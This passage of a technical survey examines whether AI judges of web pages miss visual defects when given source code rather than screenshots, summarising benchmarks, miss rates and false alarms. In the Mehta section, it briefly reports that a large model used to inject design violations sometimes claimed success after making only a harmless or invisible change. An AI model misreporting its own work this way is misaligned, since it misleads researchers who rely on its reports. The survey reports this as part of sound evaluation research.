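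A further experiment measured how much a critic helps the model that writes the page. Without a critic, GPT-4o's websites passed 56.0% of the tests. In the researchers' method, an agent tries out the site after each turn, checks it against every instruction so far and reports any problems, and GPT-4o then rewrites the site. This raised the pass rate to 65.3%. When the researchers replaced the agent with a critic that had the conversation but couldn't see the built website, the pass rate was 58.8%.

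The critic without access to the website produced 2.8 points of the 9.3-point gain. This may be noise, since repeated evaluations of GPT-4o's websites on a subset of the tests gave a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 points. The same critic did better on usability, which the researchers measured by comparing each site with a reference version. The win rate was 55.0% without a critic, 66.3% with the critic that couldn't see the site and 76.3% with the agent.

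Without a critic, GPT-4o's final websites had lost 21.4% of the requirements they had met in earlier turns, often because new code overwrote old features. With either critic, the net loss was about zero. A critic can detect many such losses by comparing the code with the earlier instructions, so seeing the rendered page matters less here.

The experiment tests more than detection, because GPT-4o also had to understand each complaint and fix the problem. The agent could click and type as well as look, so the 6.5-point difference between the critics doesn't isolate the value of a picture.

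### Why a small loss of agreement can hide many missed defects

An agreement rate averages over all pairs, including those where no visible defect affects the outcome. Suppose a judge with screenshots agrees with people on 70% of pairs, and rendering-only defects decide 10% of the pairs. Suppose also that without screenshots, the judge's agreement falls to 50% on those pairs, which is chance if there are no ties, but stays at 70% on the others. Its overall agreement would then fall only to 68%.

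```
overall agreement = 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 50% = 68%
```

The judge now does no better than chance on pairs where people's preference depends on a rendering-only defect, but its overall agreement has fallen by only two points. The table shows results under different assumptions, with agreement on the remaining pairs held at 70%.

| Pairs decided by a rendering-only defect | Source-only agreement on those pairs | Overall agreement |
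|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 20% | 65% |

The judge does worse than chance in the last row. This could happen if it favours pages with more elaborate code, because elaborate layouts are more likely to break.

Without screenshots, agreement in Li and colleagues' pairwise test fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. If agreement fell from 70% to 50% on the pairs decided by rendering-only defects, those pairs would make up about 6.5% of the test, or 43 of 654. The largest loss, 2.6 points, would correspond to 13%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because nobody recorded which pairs such defects had decided.

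The estimates could also be too low. The calculation assumes that a judge with screenshots handles the affected pairs as well as any others, but such a judge can overlook visible defects too, and then it loses less when the screenshots are removed. If it agreed with people on only 55% of the affected pairs, and those pairs made up 10% of the total, removing the screenshots would lower its overall agreement by only half a point.

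Many defects don't change which page wins a comparison. For example, overlapping text might appear in 40 of 100 pairs but not affect the result in 30 of them, either because the page with the overlap also lacks half the requested features and would have lost anyway, or because both pages have the same fault. A source-only judge could then miss the overlap in all 40 pairs and lose agreement on only the ten where it mattered.

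The scoring system can also make a defect count for little. Li and colleagues' list of thirteen criteria combines layout, structure and adaptation to different screens into a single criterion. If a judge notices overlapping text and lowers that score from 5 to 3, the page loses 2 points out of a possible 65. A small difference in how the judge rates error handling or code readability could offset that loss.

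A judge can change many of its verdicts with little effect on its average agreement with people. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two pages, GPT-4.1 gave an inconsistent verdict on 14.8% of the pairs, but its agreement with people changed by only 1.1 points because it gained nearly as many correct verdicts as it lost. Removing a screenshot could similarly make the judge right about some pairs by luck and wrong about others for lack of evidence.

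### How much of people's judgement the code explains

A simpler explanation for the small losses is that the source contains most of what people care about. It includes the text, the features, the logic of a game and the intended colours and layout. A missing search box is usually obvious from the code, and it may bother people more than a heading that touches the edge of its container.

Several results support this explanation. In the pairwise test, removing the code worsened all five models' results more than removing the screenshot did. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which received only code, agreed with people on 67.3% and 67.1% of the pairs, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen2.5-VL-72B did with both code and screenshots. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the code reader was slightly more accurate overall than the image evaluator.

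Li and colleagues' benchmark favours judging from the code, though. The researchers kept only requests that called for several kinds of interaction. In one example from their filtering instructions, a request for a "unique and incredibly beautiful design" scores 3 out of 10 for interaction, below the cut-off of 8. They also told annotators to put working features before looks unless the request focused on design, and to use looks to decide between two pages that both worked well. Under those rules, a page with a broken basket should lose to one with a working basket and an ugly heading.

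Three of the thirteen scoring criteria concern the quality of the code itself, such as readable names and reusable components, and a judge with only a screenshot has to guess at these. This puts the screenshot-only condition at a disadvantage, though the criteria may not have helped the judges match the annotators, who were judging the running pages. A screenshot of the opening view also can't show whether a game can be won, so part of the loss from removing the code comes from how little information the judge gets in its place.

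The advantage of code shrinks or disappears when the question is about appearance. The image evaluator matched the code reader on Wu and colleagues' design tests. Adding one screenshot to the source improved agreement by 7.2 points on Yang and colleagues' presentation pages, compared with 1.3 on interactive pages. The aesthetics scores in the same study point the other way, but the odd effect of the screenshot makes them hard to trust.

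Source code is therefore probably enough to predict many human preferences between interactive pages that load successfully. A judge that sees only the source could still miss many visible defects. For example, it could notice a broken shopping basket on one page and correctly prefer a second page, without noticing that a banner half hides the second page's heading.

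## Finding a specific fault from the source alone

No published study appears to have measured how often a judge that sees only the source code misses overflow, covered elements, conflicting style rules, substituted fonts, stretched images or invisible text. Measuring this requires giving the judge pages with known faults and checking whether it reports them. Its agreement with human preferences doesn't show whether it would notice a specific fault, such as a half-hidden heading. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models repair faulty pages, usually after researchers have told them something about the problem.

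### Measuring a miss rate

The experiment needs pages that people have checked and found free of visible faults. It also needs a fixed environment, with one browser, one window size and known fonts, images and data. The researchers would then:

1. take a screenshot of a clean page
2. inject one defect, and record its type and the element it affects
3. take another screenshot and confirm that the defect is visible
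4. give the faulty page to a model in three separate sessions, as source code, as a screenshot and as both
5. do the same with clean pages
6. ask the same open question every time, such as "What visible faults does this page have, if any?"

An answer should count only if it names the right element and the right problem. For the dialog behind the header, "the header covers the dialog's title" counts, but "there may be layout problems" is too vague.

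Suppose a judge working from the source reports overflow on 70 of 100 pages that have it and on 60 of 100 clean pages. Working from screenshots, it reports overflow on 65 of the faulty pages and 5 of the clean ones. It misses fewer faults with the source (30% compared with 35%), but its reports from the source are of little use to a developer because it reports overflow on most pages, whether or not they have it.

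The researchers should report both rates separately for each type of defect. A judge might find most of the white-on-white text but almost none of the stretched photographs, so its average would depend mainly on how many of each the researchers had injected.

If a judge sees only the source code, the researchers also have to provide the window size and the installed fonts. They need to count separately any defects that still can't be determined from this information, such as most stretched photographs.

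About 100 pages of each type would be enough to detect large differences. Zhang and colleagues chose that number for each combination of CSS property and difficulty in their benchmark. At that size, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when a model finds half the changes. Using the same pages in every condition makes comparisons more precise. For example, suppose a judge misses 60 of 100 defects when given only the source and 40 when also given a screenshot, with 35 defects missed both times. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 5.1 points, compared with 6.9 if each condition had used different pages.

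### Confirming the change in pixels

An edit to the CSS may have no effect on the screen, so researchers have to check each injected defect. Zhang and colleagues describe a suitable check in their May 2026 paper. They change one CSS property of one element, such as its font size, opacity or spacing, and render the page again in a window of 1,280 by 800 pixels. A program then gets the element's bounding box (the rectangle around it) from the browser and compares the two screenshots. It keeps the pair only if all of these are true:

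- the selector for the changed element matches something on the page
- at least one pixel inside the bounding box has changed
- no pixel outside the box has changed

Requiring pixels to change inside the box excludes edits that another declaration overrides. Suppose a researcher replaces `text-white` with `text-black` on a link, but an unlayered rule makes all links blue. The source changes, but the page looks the same. Without the pixel check, a judge that correctly reported no fault would be marked as having missed one.

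Zhang and colleagues forbid changes outside the box so that each pair tests whether a model detects one particular property. This rule excludes edits that move other parts of the page, such as enlarging a heading, which pushes down every paragraph below it.

Rejecting any defect that changes pixels outside the edited element's box is too strict for a study of rendering-only defects. It would exclude the dialog title that disappears behind the header because `main` has `opacity: 0.99`. `main` contains only a fixed-position element, so its own box has no height and every changed pixel is outside it. The rule would also exclude text that overflows a box someone has made too small. A miss-rate study should allow changes anywhere on the page and have people confirm that they all belong to one fault.

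People also have to confirm that the change is a fault. A button with slightly rounder corners passes the pixel check but isn't a fault. Many of the changes in this benchmark are equally harmless, and the models compare two screenshots and never read the source. Its results therefore can't provide the missing figures for how often models overlook faults when given only the source.

Zhang and colleagues rendered the same HTML twice for 500 further pairs to see whether models would report differences that weren't there. Researchers could also use such pairs to test their own setup. If two renderings of an unchanged page differ, an animation or a late-loading font could look like an injected defect.

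### Natural faults in DesignBench

*DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing, editing and repairing web pages. For the repair test, five doctoral students searched pages from real websites and AI coding tools for display problems. They found 111 pages with naturally occurring faults and repaired each page by hand.

Misalignment made up 42.2% of the problems, crowding 18.7%, covered elements 18.1%, overflow 11.4%, poor colour or contrast 6.6% and overlapping text 3.0%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 166 labels, or about 1.5 per page, so only about five labels were for overlapping text.

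The models had to return repaired code. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10, and human reviewers found 92% of a sample of 111 scores accurate. The table shows the average repair scores.

| Model | Image only | Code only | Code and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.81 | 6.70 | 6.85 |
| GPT-4o | 5.70 | 6.53 | 6.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.47 | 6.67 | 6.25 |
| Pixtral 124B | 5.38 | 6.55 | 6.58 |
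| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.32 | 6.23 | 6.27 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.79 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Average of all nine | 4.60 | 5.63 | 5.36 |

All nine models did better with code alone than with an image alone. Adding the image to the code raised three models' scores by at most 0.15 points and lowered the other six. Results were similar for editing, where Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini scored about 8.4 with code alone, 7.4 to 7.7 with an image alone, and 8.4 to 8.5 with both.

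The image-only condition is a poor test of whether a model can see a fault. Without the code, the model has to recreate the page from the picture, so it may lose points for an inaccurate copy even if it has diagnosed the fault correctly. Comparing results from code alone with results from code plus an image is fairer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty using images to identify problems and locate the code to change. The newest model in the test dates from February 2025, so current models may be better at using screenshots.

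The models also had to identify which of the six problem types each page had. Average accuracy was 27%, and GPT-4o did best with 40%. The paper doesn't specify whether the models had the code, the image or both for this test.

An accuracy of 27% doesn't mean a miss rate of 73%, because naming an extra, incorrect type may also have lowered the score. The published figures don't correspond to whole numbers of pages, so partly correct answers apparently earned partial credit. If they did, and no page had the same label twice, always answering "misalignment" would have scored at least 38%, almost as much as GPT-4o. The test included no pages without defects, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate.

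### Injected defects in WebCompass

Lei and colleagues based their eleven defect types on more than 200 community submissions to v0 and on related GitHub issues. They selected 50 well-made sites, each with 32,000 to 64,000 characters of code, and made a multi-page version of each. A language model then injected the defects.

| Defect type | What the injection does |
|---|---|
| Covered element | Gives an element the wrong `z-index` |
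| Crowding | Removes or reduces spacing |
| Overlapping text | Makes text run out of its container and over its neighbours |
| Misalignment | Moves an element out of line with the others |
| Poor contrast | Makes the text colour too similar to the background |
| Overflow | Puts too much content in a box of fixed size |
| Distorted proportions | Gives an element extreme dimensions |
| Loss of interactivity | Disables a control or blocks clicks on it |
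| Semantic error | Replaces a meaningful tag, such as `h1`, with a plain `div` |
| Nesting error | Puts one link inside another, for example |
| Missing attributes | Removes `alt` text or accessibility labels |

Basing the fault types on real submissions makes them realistic, but doesn't guarantee that each injected fault is visible. The paper's quality checks include confirming that every page renders without fatal errors and a final human review, but not a pixel comparison of the clean and faulty versions.

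In 300 repair tasks, the model gets the code and a written hint about the defects. Another 300 tasks add a screenshot. Comparing the two sets could show how much a screenshot helps, but the paper combines their scores in its main table and reports them separately in charts. It therefore has no paired scores to compare with DesignBench's.

Lei and colleagues report that each model made about the same mix of errors with and without a screenshot. They infer that the main weakness is reasoning rather than perception. This is weak evidence, because a screenshot could halve the number of errors of every kind without changing the mix.

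The combined scores show that models often left the fault in place even after a hint. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, scoring 54.2 out of 100 for correcting the cause and 72.0 for matching the correct page. Even so, 49% of its errors were failures to address the defect.

Loss of interactivity, nesting errors and overlapping text were among the easiest defects to repair, while semantic errors, crowding and missing attributes were the hardest. Injecting one of these three hardest defects removes something useful, such as a heading tag, spacing or a label, and may leave no line that looks wrong. By contrast, a model can repair a control blocked by `pointer-events: none` by finding and deleting that declaration. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, since a model can notice missing spacing without knowing how much to restore.

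On repair tasks where models had only the code and no screenshots, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, scored higher than the text-only Qwen3-32B. It scored 26.0 compared with 21.4 for correcting the cause, and 42.2 compared with 33.7 for matching the correct page. Lei and colleagues suggest that it has a better internal sense of how code will look when rendered. If so, training on images could improve a judge that has only the source code. But the two models may also differ in other parts of their training.

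### Repairing CSS without seeing the page

The models in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (August 2026) had less evidence than a source-only judge normally gets. They received a shortened version of the page's CSS, with no HTML or screenshot. Their task was to write extra CSS that would improve the page on 18 accessibility criteria, such as text contrast, line height and whether the page fits a 320-pixel window. The prompt listed the criteria but not which ones the page failed.

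The researchers tried six small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on twenty live websites. Ten sites, including Ryanair and Temu, had obvious accessibility faults, and the other ten, including GOV.UK and Wikipedia, had good reputations for accessibility. One person counted the criteria each page failed before and after the change. StarCoder2 never produced usable CSS, so the results come from 100 trials of the other five models.

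| Sites | Improved | Worsened | No net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with obvious faults | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| 10 with good accessibility | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 24 | 20 | 56 |

Chance could easily explain the small excess of improvements, but the study doesn't rule out an effect of blind repair. Each model worked on only ten sites of each kind, and the researchers calculate that with a sample that small they could reliably detect only very large effects.

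Their main explanation is that "the model cannot see". The models mostly improved font size and line height, which a single declaration can change for the whole page. Contrast depends on which text appears on which background, and the models worsened it about as often as they improved it. They almost never improved criteria that depend on the whole layout, such as how the page behaves in a narrow window or at high zoom.

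However, the missing HTML could explain some of these failures. The invisible label on the blue button, for example, can't be deduced from the CSS alone. The researchers also blame the shortened CSS, because new declarations can clash with rules the model hasn't seen. None of the models had the full source or a screenshot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing code from that of the missing image or the models' small size.

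The researchers then built a program that tests every edit on the rendered page. It keeps an edit only if the total number of faults falls and no new type appears. Otherwise, it restores the page and tries again, up to a total of three attempts. In tests, the program rejected all 126 harmful edits and accepted correct repairs for all 30 faulty pages, but these edits were prepared for the tests, not written by a model. The researchers plan to use the program to compare how language models repair the same injected defects with and without images.

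### Code critics and visual critics

Some systems use one model to criticise a page's appearance and another to criticise its code. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system on 600 requests for web pages. A visual critic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets the request and a screenshot. A code critic then gets the request, the code and the visual critic's comments, and combines them into advice for revising the page.

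The weakest page-writing model in the study was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One round of criticism raised its average score by 6.2%, and three rounds raised it by 8.7%. Asking it to revise its pages without any criticism raised the score by 1.5%. The researchers also report a gain of 17.8%, but that figure counts only the highest-scoring version of each page. The same automated judge selected and scored those versions, so lucky scores probably inflate the gain.

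These gains don't show how much seeing the page helps by itself. The researchers never ran the code critic without the visual critic's comments, which it was told to prioritize. The visual critic, Claude, was also a stronger model than the one that wrote the pages and read the code. Some of the gain may therefore come from Claude's better understanding of the request, which it might also have shown if it had read the code.

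The individual scores are no clearer. After three rounds with the DeepSeek model, the score for how well the page met the request rose by 16.8% when the judge looked at the screenshot and 9.2% when it read the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the gains were 2.2% and 10.7%. Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating the effects because it included a critic that couldn't see the website, but it also measured the finished pages rather than the faults each critic found.

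### Described and undescribed faults

All these experiments gave the models some guidance about what to look for.

| Experiment | Evidence | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, repair | Code, an image or both | The page has display problems |
| Xiao and colleagues, identification | Not specified | The six possible types |
| Lei and colleagues | Code, with or without a screenshot | Hints about the defects |
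| *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* | Shortened CSS | 18 criteria to improve |
| Sansford and colleagues, visual critic | A screenshot | The request and aspects to examine |

A description of the fault greatly narrows the search. If someone reports that a header covers a dialog's title, a developer can start with those two elements and trace their stacking contexts. Without the report, the developer has to consider every pair of elements that could overlap, and a page with 200 elements has 19,900 pairs. Most pairs are too far apart to overlap, but the developer has to work that out from the source, and also has to consider overflow, fonts, colours and images.

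Even a vague hint also tells a model that something is wrong, so the model can simply change the most suspicious declaration. Without a hint, a judge has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to report, and will sometimes report a fault on a clean page. A precise description also helps a model check its repair. If the described fault is that the header covers the title, for example, the model can check whether it would still do so after the change.

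The number of faults a model repairs doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the number it would detect. A model might detect the covered dialog but only raise its `z-index` from 9999 to 99999, which changes nothing. Another might remove the fault by accident while simplifying the page's CSS.

### Clues left by injected defects

An injected defect can be easier to find in the source than a natural one because the edit itself may look odd. Suppose a page lists several features, each with an icon and a title. A researcher could misalign the last one by adding a margin:

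```css
.feature            { padding: 16px; }
.feature:last-child { margin-left: 37px; }
```

A reader can suspect the margin without working out the layout, because 37 pixels is an unusual value and no other feature has a margin. The last title could also start 37 pixels too far to the right even though every line of CSS looks ordinary, if its icon file is 61 pixels wide and the others are 24.

The "how" of injecting a defect affects how obvious the clue in the source is. Zhang and colleagues make some of their changes with inline styles, which would stand out in a page that otherwise uses only classes. Lei and colleagues asked a language model for "explainable" defects, which may favour simple causes. For instance, their covered elements come from a wrong `z-index`, while one that occurs naturally may come from a fade effect in another file.

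A source-only miss rate based on injected defects would therefore probably be too low for natural ones. One exception is a missing or misused viewport tag, which was the most common cause of failure in Guo and colleagues' AI-written pages. A judge can find this fault by checking for a single line.

Researchers could test for this effect with decoys, meaning edits that look suspicious but don't change the rendered page. The pixel check already yields some, because it discards edits that another declaration overrides. If a judge reports a fault on pages with decoys as often as on pages where the same kind of edit is visible, it is probably reacting to odd code rather than working out how the page looks.

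Using natural faults with known repairs would avoid the problem. Each of Xiao and colleagues' 111 faulty pages has a version that a person repaired, which could serve as the clean page after another check for remaining faults. A judge could then receive each version as source alone, as a screenshot alone, and as the two together. But the collection is too small to give reliable rates for every type of fault. It has only about five cases of overlapping text, so one extra miss would change the rate for that type by about 20 percentage points.

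## What judges miss even when they see the rendered page

A judge that reads only the source may miss faults that it would also miss in a screenshot. Suppose a set of pages has 100 visible faults, and a model finds 30 from the source and 45 from screenshots, including 20 that it finds both ways. Of the 70 faults it misses in the source, it finds only 25 in screenshots. It misses the other 45 either way, so the lack of a screenshot can't explain those misses.

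Researchers have found that even current models often miss a large share of faults when they have a screenshot and no code. The share depends heavily on the type of fault and on how precise the answer has to be.

### Faults injected into phone screens

*ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,765 phone screenshots without any code or a picture of the intended design. The models had to decide whether each screen was clean or faulty, draw a box around any fault and explain it. Of the screenshots, 607 were clean and 2,158 had one injected fault each.

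A program injected each fault by editing the code of an HTML page that imitated a phone app. It then rendered the page again and read the changed element's position from the DOM, so the researchers knew exactly where the fault was. The program discarded any fault that wasn't visible on the first screen.

Of the faults, 1,238 were style mismatches, such as a square-cornered button among round ones. The other 920 were "general" faults, which would be wrong in any design.

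| General fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Cropped or missing image, null value or needless ellipsis | 347 |
| Overlapping elements | 115 |
| Two options selected where only one is possible | 111 |
| A block in a different typeface | 77 |
| Low text contrast | 66 |
| Sections in the wrong order | 65 |
| A control too small to tap | 48 |
| Text overflow | 47 |
| A missing item | 44 |

Sun and colleagues report one result for all the general faults together, so the test can't show whether judges miss overflow more often than overlap, poor contrast or broken images.

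The table gives results for five commercial models and ProofJudge, a 9-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for this task. Precision is the share of a judge's boxes that matched a real fault.

| Judge | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 49% | 22% | 62% | 82% |
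| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 32% | 25% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 26% | 22% | 38% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 41% | 35% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31% | 17% | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| ProofJudge | 59% | 25% | 62% | 2% | 9% |

The commercial models missed 51% to 69% of the general faults. Claude Opus 5.5 missed the fewest, but it also flagged most of the clean screens, so its reports are weak evidence of a fault. ProofJudge found more of the general faults with far fewer false alarms, but it missed three quarters of the style faults.

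The judge may have noticed some of these missed faults but located them badly. A box counted only if its overlap with the correct box was at least half the area the two covered together. If a judge drew a 300-by-100-pixel box around a whole card to report a faulty 100-by-20-pixel label inside it, the ratio would be only 0.07, and the fault would count as missed.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised every judge's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of faults found. Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 0.37 to 0.43 and ProofJudge's from 0.48 to 0.50. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to general faults on small elements.

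Giving the models more time to reason didn't clearly help. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at five levels of reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at three on 138 of the pages. Repeating a run at the same level changed F1 by up to 0.08, and no level beat the default by more than that.

### Broken words and touching letters

A second test in the same study used 367 faults in the layout of text. It shows much larger differences between types of fault.

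| Fault | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word broken in the middle | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| An ellipsis although there is room for the text | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| Lines of a paragraph that touch | 60% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| A short label that wraps onto a second line | 43% | 26% | 43% | 26% |
| One word or character alone on the last line | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
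| Letters of a label that touch | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| *Clean pages flagged* | 32% | 49% | 80% | 15% |

The judges did best with broken words and needless ellipses, which change the text that a model reads from the image. They did worse with touching letters, which change only the gaps between characters. When letters were set 0.08 em closer together, or about 1.3 pixels in 16-pixel text, Gemini 4 Argon found 3% of the cases and GPT-6.1 Sol found 9%. This suggests that the models read text in an image more reliably than they judge small distances.

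Claude scored higher on touching letters, at 73%, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages. On another 71 pages, the researchers changed the spacing of every similar element in the same way, so that none stood out. Claude flagged 96% of those pages, GPT-6.1 Sol 68%, Gemini 4 Argon 56% and ProofJudge 13%.

### Mislabelled pages and false alarms

Injecting a fault into a page's code doesn't guarantee a correct label. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 (18%) mislabelled. Either a "clean" page already had a fault, or the injected change was hidden or still looked fine. Leaving out those 85 items changed each judge's F1 by at most 0.01 and didn't alter the ranking. However, any errors among the unchecked items remain, and there could be several hundred if they are equally common there.

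Some of the apparent false alarms were correct because the supposedly clean pages had real defects. Three AI judges examined 75 such generated pages from an earlier, smaller version of the test, and on 13 of them at least two judges marked the same place. The problems included a send button cut off at the edge of the screen and a floating button that covered rows of a list. Removing the faulty pages reduced the false-alarm rate on this set from 20% to 16% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 41% to 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini was one of the three judges, so pages it had flagged were more likely to be removed, but most of its false alarms still remained.

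On six other pages, the judges objected only to the cut-off last column of a row that scrolls sideways. The researchers kept these pages labeled as clean because a partly visible column is a common hint that there is more to see.

A judge can also mistake an app's content for a display fault. *Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps* (2026) describes a model that reported a blank area after an app switched to its dark theme. The area was blank because the app had no events or tasks to show, and it would have been blank in the light theme too. A single screenshot isn't enough to rule out a fault here.

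In another report from the same study, the navigation bar showed "Acces..." instead of "Access Points" at a larger font size. The study also counts this as a false alarm, because the app truncates long text by design. That classification is more debatable, because the user loses part of the label.

### Overflow and overlap in UI-Lens

*UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results by type of defect. Its benchmark has 4,759 screens in Chinese, annotated by design experts. Ten models averaged an F1 of 20.36% for text overflow and 31.21% for overlapping containers, which the researchers describe as close to random.

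Sun and colleagues cite a slightly different average for text overflow, 22.19% across nine models, and the supplement to *UI-Lens* also lists nine models. Both averages could be right if the tenth model had an F1 of about 4%.

The models had a lot of help. Each prompt covered one type of defect and included a definition, a list of exceptions and steps to follow. For text overflow, the model had to consider only text in a container with visible edges and ignore watermarks. The score depended only on whether the model correctly reported the defect as present or absent, not on where it located the defect.

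These averages don't give exact miss rates. An F1 of 20% could mean that a model found one defect in eight and half of its reports were correct, or that it found one in nine and made no false reports. In both cases, it would have missed nearly nine defects in ten. The nine models listed also date from November 2024 to August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

UI-Lens also can't be used to compare judges that see screenshots with judges that see only source code. Designers made many of its defects in Figma, an interface design tool. To shorten a label, for instance, they covered part of the text with a rectangle in the background colour and typed an ellipsis on top. These defects exist only in the image, so there is no faulty code to give a source-only judge.

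### Detectors trained on faulty screens

Researchers were training models to recognise display faults before general-purpose language models could read images well. *Owl Eyes* (2020) examined 10,330 screenshots from app testers and found display faults in 4,470 (43.2%). It sorted the faults into covered components, overlapping text, missing images, null values and blurred screens, and introduced a detector called OwlEye.

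Its successor, Nighthawk, by Liu and colleagues, also locates the fault. Of the 199 real screenshots it flagged, 164 were faulty. It found 79% of the overlapping text and did worst on covered components.

Sun and colleagues later tested their judges on 600 Android screenshots from the OwlEye collection, half of them faulty. The judges only had to label each screenshot clean or faulty.

| Judge | Faulty screenshots flagged | Normal screenshots flagged |
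|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 53% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 28% |
| ProofJudge | 71% | 25% |

Gemini 4 Argon missed 4% of these faulty screenshots, compared with 62% of the general faults in the main test. A blurred screen or missing image may be easier to detect than a slightly faint label. The scoring is also more lenient, because a judge gets credit for calling a screenshot faulty even if it flagged something harmless and missed the real fault. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 63% of the normal screenshots, so its perfect score on the faulty ones probably includes many that it flagged for the wrong reason.

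ProofJudge did worse here than the commercial models, although it had found more of the general faults than any other judge in the main test. ProofJudge may have had an advantage in that test because the same program injected the faults into its training examples and the test pages, though the pages themselves were different.

ProofJudge's low false-alarm rate depends on a confidence threshold. Without the threshold, it flagged 25% of the clean real screens and 58% of the clean generated ones. An earlier attempt to reduce false alarms added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean, to the training set. The resulting model learned to treat real screenshots as clean and flagged none of the faulty ones from OwlEye.

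In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on web pages instead of phone screens to detect violations of 19 design principles, such as low-contrast controls, uneven spacing and content that doesn't fit its container. Training raised the model's F1 from 36% to 84%.

A much larger model injected the violations into about 10,000 pages, but it sometimes reported success after adding only a harmless comment or an imperceptible change. The researchers therefore rendered each page again and had the larger model compare the versions before and after. They kept a violation only if the model confirmed that it was noticeable, and otherwise allowed up to three more attempts. This check removes invisible faults, but also visible ones that the larger model can't detect. The 84% may therefore be too high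 for the faults that people would notice.

Mehta and colleagues classify overflow and clipping as visible only in the screenshot. That is too strong, because a reader can deduce many cases from the code. Their model had both the HTML and the screenshots, so its score can't show which it needed.

The *Minuku* paper, which presents a detector for mobile apps, argues that general-purpose models lack specific knowledge of what a correct display looks like, so it trains a model on a small set of examples to learn what to expect. ProofJudge's results partly support this argument, since training helped a small model find more general faults than much larger ones did. But the same training left it unable to notice most touching lines and letters.

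### Adding the code to the screenshot

Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol both the HTML and a screenshot of 85 pages on which one element had the wrong corner radius, colour or surface, and of 40 clean pages. They told the model to fix whatever didn't match the rest of the page, or to return the page unchanged.

GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 95% of the faults and changed 12% of the clean pages. In the main test, where it saw only the screenshot, it had found 47% of the radius faults, 40% of the colour faults and 54% of the surface faults. A radius of 9 pixels beside several of 28 is easy to spot in a style sheet, but on the screen it is a small difference at the corners of a button.

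But the two tests aren't directly comparable. The repair instruction told the model what kind of fault to look for, and the injected code may have stood out. In a first run, later discarded, the researchers wrote the fault as an inline style marked `!important`, and the model found it as often without a hint as with an exact description. They then moved the fault into an ordinary rule in the page's style sheet, but acknowledge that its long selector may still have been a clue. They didn't test the model with the code alone, without the screenshot.

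Incorrect reports from another judge made the repairs worse. When GPT-6.1 Sol received Gemini 4 Argon's findings and was told to change nothing else, it repaired only 55% of the faults.

### What one screenshot leaves out

In all these tests, the screenshot showed the fault. On a real website, a fault may appear only at a different window size, further down the page or after a click. In Guo and colleagues' sample, for example, nearly all the failures were on phones.

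*Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of window size on 50 Android apps. A program explored each app in full-screen mode, then split the screen, folded the device and dragged the edges of the window. People counted the faults in the resulting screenshots.

| Fault | Full screen | Split or folded | Increase |
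|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off text | 1,242 | 3,528 | 184% |
| Overlapping text | 644 | 1,526 | 137% |
| Covered components | 414 | 1,224 | 196% |

These are counts, so they could also have risen because the program took more screenshots in the second setting. But missing images and null values increased only slightly, which suggests that the smaller windows caused most of the increase in layout faults.

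A screenshot of the first screen can't show a heading that overflows in the footer. Sun and colleagues' program discarded such faults, so their miss rates don't include them. The screenshot also can't show an error message that appears only after the visitor submits a form.

Small details can disappear if the system shrinks the image before the model receives it. Mehta and colleagues reduced each screenshot to 448 by 544 pixels. If the original is 1,280 pixels wide, 16-pixel text becomes less than 6 pixels high, and a 3-pixel overlap becomes about 1 pixel. Shrinking doesn't explain ProofJudge's misses, though, because the model received the test images at full size.

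More screenshots would reveal more faults but also produce more false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 18% of clean screenshots, as Gemini 4 Argon did, and receives five screenshots of a clean page at different widths. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of the five 63% of the time. At ProofJudge's rate of 9% for generated screens, it would do so 38% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, because the same harmless feature is likely to mislead a judge in several screenshots of one page.

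### Measuring the page in the browser

A program in the browser can measure distances that a model judges poorly from a screenshot. The table shows some common measurements applied to earlier examples.

| Example | What the program measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email address on a phone | The width of the page's content (`scrollWidth`) and of the window | 396 and 375 pixels |
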